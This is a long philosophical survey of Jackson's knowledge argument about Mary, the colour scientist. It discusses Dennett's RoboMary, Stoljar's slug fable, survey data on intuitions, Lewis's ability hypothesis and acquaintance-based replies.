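In each of these examples, the description is built from things the audience already knows. People who have never seen a triangle know what straight lines and corners are, and readers of novels have usually seen moonlight. It is not clear which familiar things could be used to describe the look of red. Dennett said that the idea that it can't be built from anything simpler is an unargued assumption handed down from Locke and Hume. He may be right, but his examples give no reason to doubt the assumption. If the structure and dynamics argument is right, a longer description would only tell Mary more about structure.

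Other critics, George Graham and Terry Horgan, started from Michael Tye's physicalist theory that the feel of an experience is a kind of content that is ready to affect beliefs and desires. They imagined Mary Mary, the original Mary's daughter, who has also never seen colours. She accepts Tye's theory and completely understands the role it describes, so by that theory nothing about colour should surprise her. Yet surely, they argued, she would be surprised and delighted, so the theory leaves something out. Dennett accepted all of this up to the word "surely", which he thought should set off an alarm bell whenever a philosopher uses it. In his view, Tye should simply agree that Mary Mary would not be surprised.

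The disagreement is over whether knowing how you would react to red is the same as knowing what red is like. Howard Robinson, who devised the deaf scientist thought experiment, objected that the two are different and that Dennett had ignored the difference. Dennett answered that nobody had yet explained what the difference was.

### RoboMary

Dennett admitted that it is far from obvious how Mary could use her scientific knowledge to work out what red looks like, so he retold the story with a robot, first in *Sweet Dreams* and then in a 2007 paper.

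RoboMary is a Mark 19, a type of robot that normally has colour vision. Its cameras are black-and-white, but the rest of its hardware can handle colour. While it waits for colour cameras, RoboMary learns how Mark 19s encode a million shades as numbers. It writes a program that looks up the usual colour of whatever is in view and inserts the right numbers into the picture, so that a ripe banana registers as yellow. It then compares these numbers with those inside other Mark 19s looking at the same objects and corrects any mistakes. When RoboMary gets its colour cameras, it notices no difference and has to check that they are there.

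Some readers will object that robots don't have experiences. Dennett thought this objection begged the question, since materialists like him believe that people are robots of a sort, made of smaller robots. Whether real machines could have experiences is a separate question, and we can assume for the story that Mark 19s do.

A better objection is that RoboMary has simply given itself colour experiences ahead of time. Dennett's first answer was that it is only using its imagination, as Mary may. He then described a second version, Locked RoboMary, with an unbreakable program that removes all colour values from the robot's visual system. It can neither see nor imagine anything except shades of grey. It gets round this in three steps:

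1. RoboMary looks at a ripe tomato, which appears grey, and records its total reaction, which involves thousands of settings throughout its machinery. This is state A.
2. In spare memory it builds a complete model of itself without the lock, and works out how the model would react to the tomato. This is state B.
3. It notes every difference between A and B and alters its own settings until it is in state B.

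State B is the state that an experience of red would normally have caused, with all the same dispositions, but it is not itself an experience of red. According to Dennett, RoboMary can now know what seeing a red tomato is like and is not surprised when the lock comes off. He also imagined Swamp Mary, who reaches such a state by luck rather than by hard work like RoboMary. She is about to leave her room when lightning happens to put her brain into the state that seeing a rose would have caused.

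Alter, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, agrees that RoboMary ends up knowing what seeing red is like. He thinks Swamp Mary would know too, as would someone whose brain had been surgically rebuilt in the right way. None of this threatens the knowledge argument, because its supporters claim only that nobody can deduce what seeing red is like from physical information, and they can accept that there are ways to find out other than seeing red. RoboMary used its physical information to put itself into a state that amounts to having the knowledge, rather than to deduce it.

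Alter illustrates the difference with a trapezoid. You could prove from Euclid's axioms that its angles add up to 360 degrees. Or a future neuroscientist could give you a device that puts your brain into the state of someone who knows this, but that works only if you first think about the axioms for a few seconds. You learn the same thing and the axioms play a part in both cases, but you deduce it only in the first.

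Alter and Sven Walter put this objection to Dennett before the 2007 paper came out. He replied that it presupposed an "improbable and extravagant distinction" between pure deduction and other ways of using what you know to enlighten yourself. He also introduced another of Mary's daughters, Rosemary, who has seen colours all her life and knows as much science as her mother. Rosemary finds it hard to imagine *not* knowing what red looks like. Her difficulty is a limit on her imagination, not a gap in her knowledge, and perhaps the same is true of her mother's difficulty with red. Alter answers that RoboMary's lack of imagination was never the problem. If state B already contains the information about what red is like, RoboMary gets that information by entering the state, when it was supposed to work it out. If state B doesn't contain the information, it is hard to see how being in it would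 help.

Alter is right, and the order of events in Dennett's story strengthens his objection. At the end of step 2, RoboMary has a complete description of both states. If that were enough for knowing what red is like, step 3 would be unnecessary. But Dennett credits RoboMary with the knowledge only after it has entered state B. So just before step 3 the robot has all the relevant physical information and still doesn't know what seeing red is like, which is what Jackson said about Mary. Dennett could reply that RoboMary lacks only some dispositions, not a fact. That would bring him close to the ability hypothesis, on which Mary does gain something.

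RoboMary also needs the right equipment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people are supposed to be able to learn physics whatever senses they have. A scientist whose visual system could never produce visual experiences could presumably read everything Mary reads, but this seems unlikely to enable her to imagine blue. If Mary could imagine blue from her reading, that would be partly because her brain can produce visual experiences.

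Beaton (2005), in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know*, also thinks Dennett's reasoning fails, but looks for the flaw in Dennett's functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role. Beaton thinks much depends on whether Dennett is right that there is "no fact of the matter" about what subjective experience consists in.

### Slugs on a mosaic

A more cautious critic need not claim that Mary would know what red is like. According to Daniel Stoljar's ignorance hypothesis, people can't judge whether she would, because she knows physical facts that nobody has discovered yet, and some of them might be the ones she needs.

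Stoljar illustrates this in his book *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006) with a fable, retold in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Intelligent slugs live on a mosaic of triangular tiles and tiles shaped like slices of pie, and some of the slices form circles. The slugs can detect triangles and circles but not slices. Their philosophers have good reason to think that circles depend on something that isn't circular, but the only other shapes they know of are triangles, which don't seem able to produce circles. If the slugs imagined a scientist who knew every non-circular fact about the mosaic, they might feel sure that she couldn't deduce where the circles were. They would be wrong, because they would really be imagining a scientist who knew all about triangles.

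Philosophers have made this sort of mistake before. Descartes argued that nothing purely physical could use language intelligently, but he had no concept of computation. Broad, who imagined the archangel and the ammonia, thought that the facts of chemistry went beyond the facts of physics because he did not know how quantum theory explains chemical bonds. In both cases the missing facts turned out to be ordinary science, so Stoljar sees no need to suppose that humans can never understand the facts behind consciousness.

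These precedents are less encouraging than they seem, because computation and quantum theory explained how something gets done, such as producing a sentence or holding a molecule together. The reviewer doubts that more discoveries of this kind would reveal what an experience is like. Stoljar answers that a person may need a certain point of view to understand claims about experience at all, but that anyone who understood both those claims and the relevant physical facts would see the connection. For instance, someone with no concept of pain can understand the claim that John is a number but not the claim that John isn't in pain. Anyone who understands both claims sees that the second follows from the first. The reviewer accepts the general point but replies that this example doesn't help us see how physical facts could guarantee that somebody *is* having an experience.

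Supporters of the knowledge argument usually say that they don't need to know what future scientists will discover, because they already know it will be the kind of fact that can't teach Mary what an experience is like. In *The Knowledge Argument Is Either Indefensible or Redundant*, McClelland (2019) calls this the claim that their insight is "future-proof". He argues that the knowledge argument is indefensible unless they have a good reason for this claim, and that such a reason would make the Mary example redundant.

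Alter, who criticises the ignorance hypothesis in *The Matter of Consciousness*, has a reason to offer, namely that if he is right about physics, undiscovered physics will be structural too. This doesn't necessarily make the Mary case redundant, because a reason for trusting a judgement may not be enough to establish it. If a witness says she saw the butcher leave the house, good street lighting is a reason to believe her, but we couldn't work out from the lighting alone who left. Similarly, if all physics is structural, that may be a reason to trust what people think about Mary, but it doesn't show by itself that structure can never reveal what red looks like. McClelland seems right that the intuition about Mary needs some support of this kind.

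### What most people think about Mary

Jackson wanted premises that nearly everyone would grant. In *Who knows what Mary knew?*, Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022) tested whether people do grant them by presenting a version of the story to members of the US public. The key question was whether Mary knows what it is like to see red before she sees it. Of the participants, 82.1% thought that she doesn't, and this intuition was widespread in every demographic group.

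Most Americans with no philosophical training share the intuition, so philosophers probably did not acquire it from their training. Dennett knew he was asking people to give up something they find very natural, and he would have expected this result. If people reject his view because they can't picture knowing everything physical, a survey should find a large majority against him even if he is right. Gregory and colleagues could therefore have found the same 82% whether he was right or wrong. A better test would be to vary how much Mary knows, or how vividly the story describes her knowledge, and see whether people change their minds.

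The majority's answer that Mary learns something doesn't favour dualism, because people who think she lacks only an ability, an acquaintance or a concept would give the same answer. The survey suggests that people find it obvious that she learns something, but it doesn't show what kind of thing they think she learns.

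## The view that Mary gains abilities, not information

According to the ability hypothesis, Mary gains the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine seeing red, but learns no new fact. Laurence Nemirow developed this answer in a 1979 doctoral dissertation, three years before Jackson published Mary's story. Lewis gave the best-known defence of it in *What Experience Teaches* (1988), which grew out of a talk in Melbourne in July 1981. Jackson argued against the hypothesis for years before accepting it.

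### Ruling out possibilities

Lewis thought of information as something that rules out possibilities. Someone who hears that the bus leaves at nine and then hears the same news in Russian can't rule out any more possibilities the second time, so in this sense the repetition adds no information.

A short list of possibilities shows how this applies to Mary. Suppose that ripe tomatoes put people's brains into either state A or state B, and that they look to people either the way red actually looks or some other way:

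| Case | Brain state | How tomatoes look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | The way red actually looks |
| 2 | A | Some other way |
| 3 | B | The way red actually looks |
| 4 | B | Some other way |

Mary learns from her textbooks that the brain state is A, which rules out cases 3 and 4. If cases 1 and 2 are both possible, she can't learn from the textbooks which one is actual, because they are physically identical. She finds out only when she sees a tomato. Lewis used the name "the hypothesis of phenomenal information" for the idea that experience provides this kind of information.

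A physicalist believes that the physical facts fix all the facts, and so has to deny that two cases could differ only in how tomatoes look. On this view, only one case with state A is possible, and Mary has already identified it from her books, so seeing the tomato leaves her nothing to rule out. Lewis (1983) wrote in *Philosophical Papers* that accepting possibilities that differ only in this way "would be defeat". As Stoljar explains in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, Lewis did allow that a world could match ours physically and also contain some ghostly substance with no effects. But he denied that two worlds without any such substance could match physically and still differ in how tomatoes look.

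Lewis didn't believe that physics lessons could teach Mary what red looks like, so he couldn't agree with Dennett. He also thought that if physicalism is true, facts about how red looks must be a priori deducible from the physical facts, so he couldn't say that the physical facts necessitate the look of red but nobody can deduce it from them. This left him with the view that what Mary gains isn't information.

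The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises David Lewis's argument as a choice between two hypotheses. The ability hypothesis is better because it explains everything the hypothesis of phenomenal information explains and, unlike that hypothesis, is compatible with physicalism. This gives physicalists an answer to Jackson, but it won't persuade a dualist, who is willing to give up physicalism.

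Lewis called phenomenal information a "gratuitous metaphysical gloss", but Stoljar objects that people find Mary's story compelling without having any metaphysical theory. Stoljar suggests a repair from a 1995 paper in which Lewis argued that common sense includes the idea that anyone who has an experience thereby knows its essence, meaning exactly what it is. Physicalists have to reject this idea, since people feel pain without knowing which brain state pain is. Stoljar doubts that the idea is part of common sense, but if it is, it would explain why people assume that Mary discovers a fact.

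### A second helping of Vegemite

Lewis let an imaginary opponent make the case for phenomenal information. If you have never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread, you don't know what tasting it is like, and no amount of information about brains will help. If you then taste it, you will know. The opponent concludes that you will have gained information that physicalists overlook.

Lewis accepted all of this except the conclusion. A person who has tasted Vegemite can recognise the taste when she encounters it again and can imagine it at other times. She can also use her imagination to predict her own behaviour, such as whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis thought knowing what Vegemite tastes like is just having such abilities. In 1988 he listed remembering, imagining and recognising, but not predicting. Nemirow's version mentions only imagining.

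Defenders compare these abilities to practical skills that books can't teach. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* (Coleman, 2009) collects their examples. Nemirow's is wiggling one's ears, and Lewis's is using chopsticks. D. H. Mellor, who holds a similar view but doesn't aim to defend physicalism, mentions riding a bicycle. Nobody thinks that books on cycling leave out a non-physical fact about bicycles. Lewis admitted that some abilities require only information, as when someone needs only the combination to open the lock on a bank vault. He thought that knowing what an experience is like goes beyond information of that sort.

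### The data bank and the template

To explain how Mary could know everything about red and still be unable to imagine it, Lewis described a machine that combines two faculties, rather like a clock radio. One is a data bank, which stores what people tell it, reasons with it and answers questions. The other recognises patterns. When exposed to a pattern, it makes a sort of template, which it compares with patterns it meets later.

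Lewis imagined a machine that stores sentences in a data bank and recognises patterns using templates, which it can make only from patterns it has been shown. Sixty-four sentences, one for each square, completely describe a pattern of black and white squares on an eight-by-eight grid. With these in its data bank, the machine can work out anything about the pattern, such as how many squares are black or whether it is symmetrical, but it has no template for recognising it. When someone shows it the pattern, it makes a template and can recognise the pattern from then on, but it gains no new sentence to store. Lewis concluded that the machine had lacked an ability, not information, or at most had lacked information "in usable form". He thought people might be rather like this machine.

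An engineer could add a third faculty that makes templates from stored descriptions. Dennett's RoboMary does something similar when it uses a description of a brain state to put itself into that state. Lewis argued that a machine could have the first two faculties without the third.

The machine shows that it is possible to have complete information and still lack an ability, but it doesn't show that an ability is all Mary lacks. A grid of squares is pure structure, so sentences can describe it completely. Anyone who accepts the structure and dynamics argument will say that this isn't true of the look of red.

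### Worrying about other minds

In 1986 Jackson granted that Mary gains abilities on her release but held that she gains something else too. He imagined that she had once heard a lecture, in her room, on scepticism about other minds. When she first sees a tomato, she thinks she now knows more about other people's experiences. Then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising wildly from her own case. In the end she decides that she does know more. Her abilities stay the same throughout, so Jackson argued that she must have been worrying about whether she had gained factual knowledge of other people.

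The philosopher Brian Loar made a related point about grammar. After her release, Mary can think that if seeing red is like *this*, then seeing orange is probably similar. Only something that can be true or false makes sense after "if". An ability can't be true or false, so "if how to ride a bicycle, then..." makes no sense. "Seeing red is like this" therefore seems to express a truth that Mary has learned.

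Schwarz replies to objections of this sort in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*. Lewis never said that abilities are all Mary gains. He agreed that she learns that she is now seeing colours, which wasn't true before, and that she can now single out an experience as "this" and wonder whether other people have it too. He also found it plausible that she acquires new concepts and thinks new thoughts with them. In 1994 he wrote that such descriptions of Mary's case "need not be taken as rival alternatives". But he denied that any of this rules out a possible world.

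Lewis can therefore accept Loar's sentence about orange. He can also explain the worry about other minds. If the experience Mary calls "this" is a brain state, she already learned from her textbooks that other people have it. She can still wonder whether they do, because she may not realise that "this" is the state she read about.

This answer is consistent, but it relies mostly on Mary's new way of thinking about the experience and very little on her abilities. Lewis himself was unimpressed by explanations that rely on new concepts alone. He said that people who learn Russian also acquire new ways of representing things, and nobody thinks there are facts only Russian speakers can know. As Schwarz points out, that comparison assumes Mary could in principle translate her new concept of red into words she already had, which many physicalists deny.

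### Cherry red and green

Earl Conee tried to show that a person can have the ability to imagine an experience without knowing what it is like, or vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both of his cases. In one, Martha is very good at visualising shades that lie between two shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but she has seen burgundy red and fire red, and someone tells her that cherry red is midway between them. She could now imagine cherry red, but she hasn't yet done so. Conee thinks that until she does, she doesn't know what seeing it is like.

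This is a good objection to Nemirow, who requires only the ability to imagine. Lewis can reply that Martha has no experience of cherry red to remember. But he also believed that someone could gain the knowledge without the experience if magic or future neuroscience put her brain into the right state. Cath (2024) observes in *Knowing what it is like and the three "Rs"* that this person would have nothing to remember either, so remembering can't be necessary. A defender can give a better reply by comparing Martha to the template-making machine. She has the means of making a template for cherry red but hasn't made one yet, and the defender can say that knowing what the shade is like requires the template.

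Conee's other case is someone who has no visual imagination and is staring at something green. She can't imagine green, but it seems absurd to tell her that she doesn't know what seeing it is like. Nemirow answered that when we say people looking at a tomato know what seeing red is like, we take for granted that they can also imagine colours, so someone who lacks that ability may lack the knowledge too. Cath (2024) objects in *Knowing What It Is Like* that Nemirow has shown only that the knowledge and the ability normally go together.

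Nanay (2009), in *Imagining, Recognizing and Discriminating*, doubts that anyone can see colours without being able to visualise them, and thinks a merely imaginary example wouldn't matter to a theory about human beings. But sighted people with aphantasia form poor mental images or none, and they can still be excellent at recognising what they see. So Conee's example isn't far-fetched, and it seems right that such a person knows what green is like while she is looking at it.

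Nanay's own objection to Lewis is that some people who lost their sight late in life can still visualise red, and say they know what seeing it is like, but can no longer recognise it. Nanay suggests replacing Lewis's list of abilities with the ability to tell experiences apart. On this version, a person knows what seeing red is like if she can distinguish having or imagining that experience from having or imagining any other. These blind people can do this with imagined colours, and Conee's starer can do it with real ones.

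Lewis may not need this change. A blind person could still have the ability to recognise an *experience* of red but have no opportunity to use it, like a pianist without a piano. Nanay replies that if abilities can be this hypothetical, everyone has the ability to travel at the speed of light, and Mary could already recognise red in her room. The claim about Mary seems wrong. If surgeons stimulated a blind person's brain to produce an experience of red, she would find it familiar, whereas Mary would not have if they had done the same to her in her room.

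Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, concludes that Lewis's abilities don't amount to phenomenal knowledge, singly or together. If all three together made up the knowledge, each would be necessary for it. But someone can learn what an experience is like the first time they have it, before remembering any experience of that kind. Lewis could reply that the ability to remember an experience may begin as soon as the experience does. That reply doesn't help with the person whose knowledge comes from magic, so he would do better to drop remembering from the list.

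Michael Tye conceded that none of Lewis's abilities is necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first considered identifying the knowledge with an ability to think of one's present experience as "this". But Mary might be distracted when she first sees red, and pay no attention to her experience. She would have that ability without using it, and Tye thought she would not yet know what seeing red is like. In 2000 he proposed a mixed account, which a person can satisfy in either of two ways:

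1. She is attending to the experience now and knows something about it that she would express with "this", such as that this is an experience of red.
2. She has Lewis's abilities.

The first clause covers Conee's starer, and the second covers people who know what red is like but are looking at something else. The drawback is that Mary now gains propositional knowledge while she looks at her first tomato, so to remain a physicalist, Tye had to add that the fact she learns is physical. Lewis's answer to Jackson then applies only once she has looked away.

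### Could Mary imagine red all along?

Kind argues in *Mary's Powers of Imagination* that Mary doesn't gain the ability to imagine seeing red, because she already had it in her room. She would have imagined it badly, but people often imagine things badly, and this still counts as imagining them. For example, a mother may find that her newborn has much more hair than she imagined, but she was still imagining him.

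The obvious repair is to say that Mary gains the ability to imagine red *correctly*. Mellor explained this as imagining an experience in a way that lets a person recognise it when she has it. Paul Noordhof preferred "identify" to "recognise", because people can recognise only what they have met before. Nanay's version appeals to the ability to tell experiences apart, but Kind objects that this has little to do with imagining them correctly. A drawing can be a good likeness of someone without enabling people to tell him from his twin.

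Kind then presents a dilemma about how strict "correctly" should be. The novelist Mark Haddon, who is not autistic, won praise for imagining the mind of a narrator who seems to be. Temple Grandin, an animal scientist, imagines how a place looks and sounds to a cow, and the equipment she designs keeps cattle calmer. A very strict standard would mean that Haddon and Grandin have failed, but if the standard is loose enough for them to succeed, Mary may have succeeded too. Defenders also can't define imagining an experience correctly as imagining it in a way that fits the person's knowledge of what it is like, since they are trying to explain that knowledge.

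Cath has an account of accuracy that seems to avoid the dilemma. The more a mental image shares the felt qualities of actually tasting Vegemite, the more accurately it captures the taste. This account isn't circular, because it doesn't mention knowledge. It also allows Haddon and Grandin to succeed in part, while Mary's grey images have nothing of red's hue. Knowing what an experience is like would then have to come in degrees, which Cath thinks is plausible anyway.

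### How cyclists keep their balance

Coleman is willing to grant that Mary gains only abilities. He argues that this doesn't settle whether she learns a fact, because the abilities may depend on one. For example, someone learning to ride a bicycle gradually learns, by falling off and trying again, that one feeling means she is toppling and another means she is upright. Later she keeps track of these feelings without paying attention to them. People similarly learn how chopsticks feel when held properly. Even a skilled ear-wiggler practises in front of a mirror until she can feel where her ears are.

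If Coleman is right, each of these skills depends on knowing what certain sensations are like. The comparison with cycling then can't show that Mary learns no fact, since cyclists also have the kind of knowledge that is in dispute in Mary's case. Gertler similarly argues that people can recognise an experience of red because they know what it is like, not the other way round.

Defenders of the ability view might cite a robot that rides a bicycle without feeling anything, but Coleman dismisses this example because Mary is human and learns as humans do. Still, Lewis only needs to show that sensations can train a skill without the learner first knowing some truth about them. His machine gets its template directly from exposure to a pattern, and Coleman's description of cyclists doesn't rule out that people learn the same way. Coleman is right, though, that the comparisons prove less than defenders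 suppose. The chopsticks example shows that books can't teach every skill, but not that what Mary gains involves no fact.

### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Lewis and Nemirow relied on Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something, which he held to be an ability, and knowing a truth. Stanley and Williamson rejected this distinction in *Knowing How* (2001). On their view, a woman who knows how to swim knows that a certain way of moving is a way for her to swim. A non-swimmer on the bank may point at a swimmer and know the same thing about the same way of moving. But the swimmer knows it under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means that she thinks of the movement in the way that guides someone doing it.

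By the same reasoning, if Mary learns how to imagine red, she learns that a certain way is a way to imagine red. That is propositional knowledge, which the ability hypothesis says she doesn't gain.

Stoljar turns this into a dilemma. If Mary already knew in her room that this was a way to imagine red, she may still gain an ability when she leaves, just as a pianist who loses her arms can no longer play but still knows how. But then Mary gains no knowledge-how, and the hypothesis no longer explains why she seems to learn something. If she didn't already know it, she learns a truth, and a physicalist has to explain why she didn't know it before.

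Yuri Cath answered in 2009 that Mary knows the same truth before and after her release. In her room she knows it only theoretically, and after seeing red she knows it under a practical mode of presentation. So she enters a new state of knowledge without learning a new truth. Stoljar doubts that Lewis would have accepted this, since Lewis was scathing about explaining Mary's progress by any propositional knowledge that doesn't rule out possibilities. But other defenders of the ability hypothesis can accept it.

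Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that these modes can't explain, as Stanley and Williamson need them to, how someone can know that a certain way is a way to swim and still not know how to swim. If Glick is right, Cath's answer fails, but the objection it was meant to address also becomes much weaker.

Stoljar prefers to keep the abilities but not call them knowledge-how. He points out that "what it is like to see red" can refer to a question, as when Mary *wonders* what it is like, or to a type of experience, as when she *loves* what it is like. "Mary knows what it is like" could therefore mean that she knows the answer to the question, or that she knows the experience in the way people know a city. Stoljar suggests that Lewis meant the second, and that knowing an experience in this sense is having abilities towards it.

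But Mary seems to gain information as well as getting to know an experience. She might well say that she had always wondered what seeing red is like and now she knows. Cath argues that what a person wonders about is a question, so Mary must have found an answer to it.

Stoljar also objects to the whole approach, because he thinks the argument against physicalism doesn't depend on Mary's experience being new to her. To a scientist who has seen colours all her life and has every ability on Lewis's list, it may still seem that she couldn't work out from even a complete description of a stranger's brain whether he is seeing red. She can already recognise, remember and imagine red, so the ability hypothesis doesn't explain what she is missing.

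### Keeping the knowledge afterwards

The abilities may work better as an account of how people keep phenomenal knowledge after an experience ends. Cath defends this more modest claim, and argues that none of the three abilities is always required. A person may be unable to call the smell of nutmeg to mind but still recognise it as soon as she smells it. A man with aphantasia can't picture his mother's face, but it would be strange to say that he doesn't know what seeing it is like, since he won't be surprised when he sees her.

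In a harder case, the philosopher Barbara Montero remembers *that* her labour pains hurt but says she can't remember what they felt like. She thinks people can't bring pains back to mind at all, and so know what a pain is like only while they are in it. Cath replies that people do recognise a pain when it returns, which may be enough for knowing what it is like. He thinks Lewis's abilities are central members of a cluster, and that how many of them a person needs depends on the context and on what the speaker cares about.

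This version survives most of the counterexamples, but it no longer answers Jackson, because it doesn't explain what Mary gains while she is looking at the tomato. Conee can accept it too. He thinks Mary knows the experience then just by having and noticing it, and that Lewis's abilities may be how she goes on knowing it later.

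## The view that Mary gains acquaintance, not information

Conee's claim that Mary knows what red is like just by having and noticing the experience draws on a distinction that Bertrand Russell made famous, between knowledge by acquaintance and knowledge by description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* explains it as the difference between first-hand and second-hand knowledge. People know their own pains directly but know the chemistry of their brains only indirectly. Someone who has read every guidebook to Athens knows many truths about the city but isn't acquainted with it until she goes there. According to the acquaintance hypothesis, Mary's books had already taught her every truth about the look of red, and on her release she becomes acquainted with it by seeing it.

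The comparison with Athens can't show that a person learns what an experience is like without learning a truth. Visitors usually learn things their guidebooks left out, such as how steep a street is, but a complete book would have included those. No book could teach them how the city looks, sounds and smells, but this is the sort of knowledge in dispute in Mary's case.

Russell's own theory doesn't help either. Crane explains in *Tye on Acquaintance and the Problem of Consciousness* (2012) that Russell held that people can understand a proposition only if they are acquainted with everything that makes it up. If so, Mary could understand in her room that tomatoes have whatever look fire engines have, but not any proposition that contained the look itself. Seeing a tomato would let her understand new propositions, some of them true. A physicalist who says that Mary gains acquaintance but no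 new truth therefore has to drop this part of Russell's theory.

### Two senses of "knows about"

Churchland used the distinction against Jackson in 1985. In *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* he reconstructed the knowledge argument like this:

1. Mary knows about all brain states and all of their properties.
2. Mary does not know about all sensations and all of their properties.
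3. So sensations and their properties are not brain states and their properties.

The conclusion relies on Leibniz's law, the principle that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. The law doesn't apply where what people know about a thing depends on how they think of it. John may know that aspirin relieves pain without knowing that acetylsalicylic acid does, although they are the same substance. Some of Jackson's defenders replied that "knows about" is different, because anyone who knows about aspirin knows about acetylsalicylic acid, whatever she calls it. Churchland granted this point for the sake of argument.

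Churchland objected that "knows about" changes its meaning between the premises. In the first premise, it means something like having mastered the sentences in a neuroscience textbook. In the second, it means something like having a representation of redness in whatever medium the brain uses for sensory information, or being able to tell certain sensations apart. On these readings, Mary has mastered every true sentence about brain states but has no sensory representation of redness, and both could be true even if the sensation of red is a brain state. Churchland thought that the brain probably uses many kinds of representation, perhaps hundreds, and that stored sentences are only one of them. Mary in her room and a person who has seen red but knows no neuroscience might know exactly the same thing in different ways.

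Jackson agreed that this is a bad argument but denied that it was his. In his view, the first premise is false because Mary's *physical* knowledge is complete, but she doesn't know about the qualia that go with certain brain states. His question was whether someone who knows everything physical about other people knows everything about them, which depends on what Mary knows, not how she knows it.

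This answers Churchland's reconstruction but not his underlying suspicion. Jackson inferred that Mary's knowledge had been incomplete because she learns something on her release. That follows only if what she learns is a truth. If she gets to know a quality about which she already knew all the truths, she does learn something, but her books may have left nothing out. Jackson saw that the kind of knowledge could matter, but he discussed only the proposal that Mary gains abilities.

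Jackson's story about the lecture on other minds might also count against the acquaintance view, since Mary's acquaintance with red stays the same while she worries about what others experience. A physicalist can again answer that she is wondering, without recognising it, about a truth she had already learned from her books.

### Conee's third kind of knowledge

Churchland didn't commit himself to a particular account of what Mary gains. Conee did in 1994, when he argued that acquaintance is a third kind of knowledge, which consists neither in knowing truths nor in having abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his view, which in steps is:

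1. Qualia are physical properties of experiences, and experiences are physical processes.
2. In her room, Mary can learn every truth about the quale of red, including when people with normal sight have experiences with that quale.
3. To know something by acquaintance, a person has to be familiar with it in the most direct way that people can be aware of it.
4. The most direct way to be aware of a quality is to experience it.
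5. So Mary becomes acquainted with the quale only when she sees red, and she need not learn any new truth about it.

The acquaintance view handles the cases that Conee used against the ability hypothesis. The woman who can't visualise colours is acquainted with green while she stares at it, so she knows what it is like. Martha doesn't know what cherry red is like because she isn't yet acquainted with it. The view also explains how Mary can know what red is like from the moment she sees it, before she has remembered or imagined anything.

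Step 2 is the weak point. Jackson denied that black-and-white books could teach Mary every truth about how red looks, and Conee's account of acquaintance does not show that he was wrong. It does give physicalists a consistent way to say that Mary makes real progress and physicalism is still true. This blocks the inference from her progress to a new fact, unless Jackson has an independent reason to think that she gains knowledge of a truth.

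### From acquaintance to belief

In 2000, Tye gave a mixed account that combined thoughts about "this" experience with Lewis's abilities. He gave it up in favour of acquaintance in his book *Consciousness Revisited* (2009). Crane explains that Tye started by comparing knowing with seeing. People see things and also see *that* something is the case, and in the same way they know things as well as facts. On this view, someone who is conscious of a shade of red thereby knows the shade, even if she knows no truths about it, and learning truths about it wouldn't improve this knowledge.

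Tye thought that Mary gains more than acquaintance. He described knowing what it is like to see red as a "mixture of factual and objectual knowledge", where objectual knowledge is knowledge of things. Because Mary is now acquainted with red, she can know that *this* is what experiencing it is like.

In 1990, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter connected acquaintance with belief differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought that what a person believes depends partly on how she is acquainted with the things her belief is about. So when Mary's acquaintance with red changes, she gains new beliefs and new factual knowledge, even though there is no extra fact for her to discover. This is very close to the view that she learns an old fact through a new concept.

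Grzankowski and Tye (2019), in *What acquaintance teaches*, argue that being acquainted with red isn't enough to know what seeing it is like. A person also has to know an appropriate answer to the question "What is it like to see red?", and such an answer can be true or false. In their version of the story, Mary has worn contact lenses since birth that let her see only in black and white, and one day the lenses dissolve. If she then looked at something green and took it to be red, she would be acquainted with green but still wouldn't know what seeing red is like. If she saw red but formed no thought about it, she wouldn't know either.

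Yet Grzankowski and Tye also believe that Mary could already think any thought about red that other people can, because they deny that any concepts require special experiences. If she could know all the answers while wearing her lenses, it is hard to see how she could fail to know what seeing red is like.

Grzankowski and Tye argue that to know what seeing red is like, a person has to know an answer to that question on the basis of her own acquaintance with red. Suppose that Mary sees red once, while a machine records her brain activity, and thinks that the experience is amazing. She is then given new lenses and made to forget the experience. Later she watches the recording, believing that it shows a friend. The person on the screen says that the experience is amazing, and Mary believes her. Mary is thinking about the same experience as before, in the same terms, and she is right again. But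 this time she is relying only on testimony, and she doesn't know what seeing red is like.

This means that Mary can know an answer to the question and still not know what seeing red is like. That sounds odd, because anyone who knows that Jerry ate the cake knows who ate it, however she found out. Grzankowski and Tye reply that asking what something is like resembles asking *how* it feels, and that knowing how can also depend on where the knowledge comes from. They borrow an example from Berit Brogaard about Tim, a scholar who has read a lot about skiing, including that beginners slow down by bringing the tips of their skis together. He doesn't know how to ski until he has spent ten days on the slopes with an instructor.

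A more serious difficulty is that Mary learns so little from the word "amazing". She might learn from recordings that seeing red and seeing green are both amazing and still not know how the two experiences differ in feel. So she seems to lack an answer, not just a better basis for an answer she has. Grzankowski and Tye could say that she can also point to a brain scan and truly think "This is an experience of red", but she wouldn't learn how the experience feels from that either.

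On their account, Lewis's abilities to recall, imagine and recognise an experience keep a person acquainted with it after it ends. Grzankowski expected Marmite to taste salty and beefy, but it didn't. He can still recall and imagine the taste, and thinks he would recognise it, so he is still acquainted with it. Someone who has forgotten the taste of a childhood sweet is no longer acquainted with it, even if she remembers that she liked it.

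This seems right for people who have had the experience, but Swamp Mary is a problem. The lightning gives her the abilities although she has never seen red, so she has no acquaintance with red for those abilities to sustain. Grzankowski and Tye apparently have to say she doesn't know what red is like, whereas Alter thinks she does.

### Knowing a smell and knowing Brad Pitt

The word "acquaintance" can refer to an experience or to a kind of knowledge, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against exploiting the ambiguity. If it refers to an experience, the hypothesis is only that Mary has a new experience when she sees red, which nobody denies, and the claim that she learns something would be trivial. If it refers to knowledge, it isn't clear that the knowledge contains no facts. Churchland's suggestion seems vulnerable to the charge of triviality, because having a sensory representation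 of redness sounds very much like seeing red.

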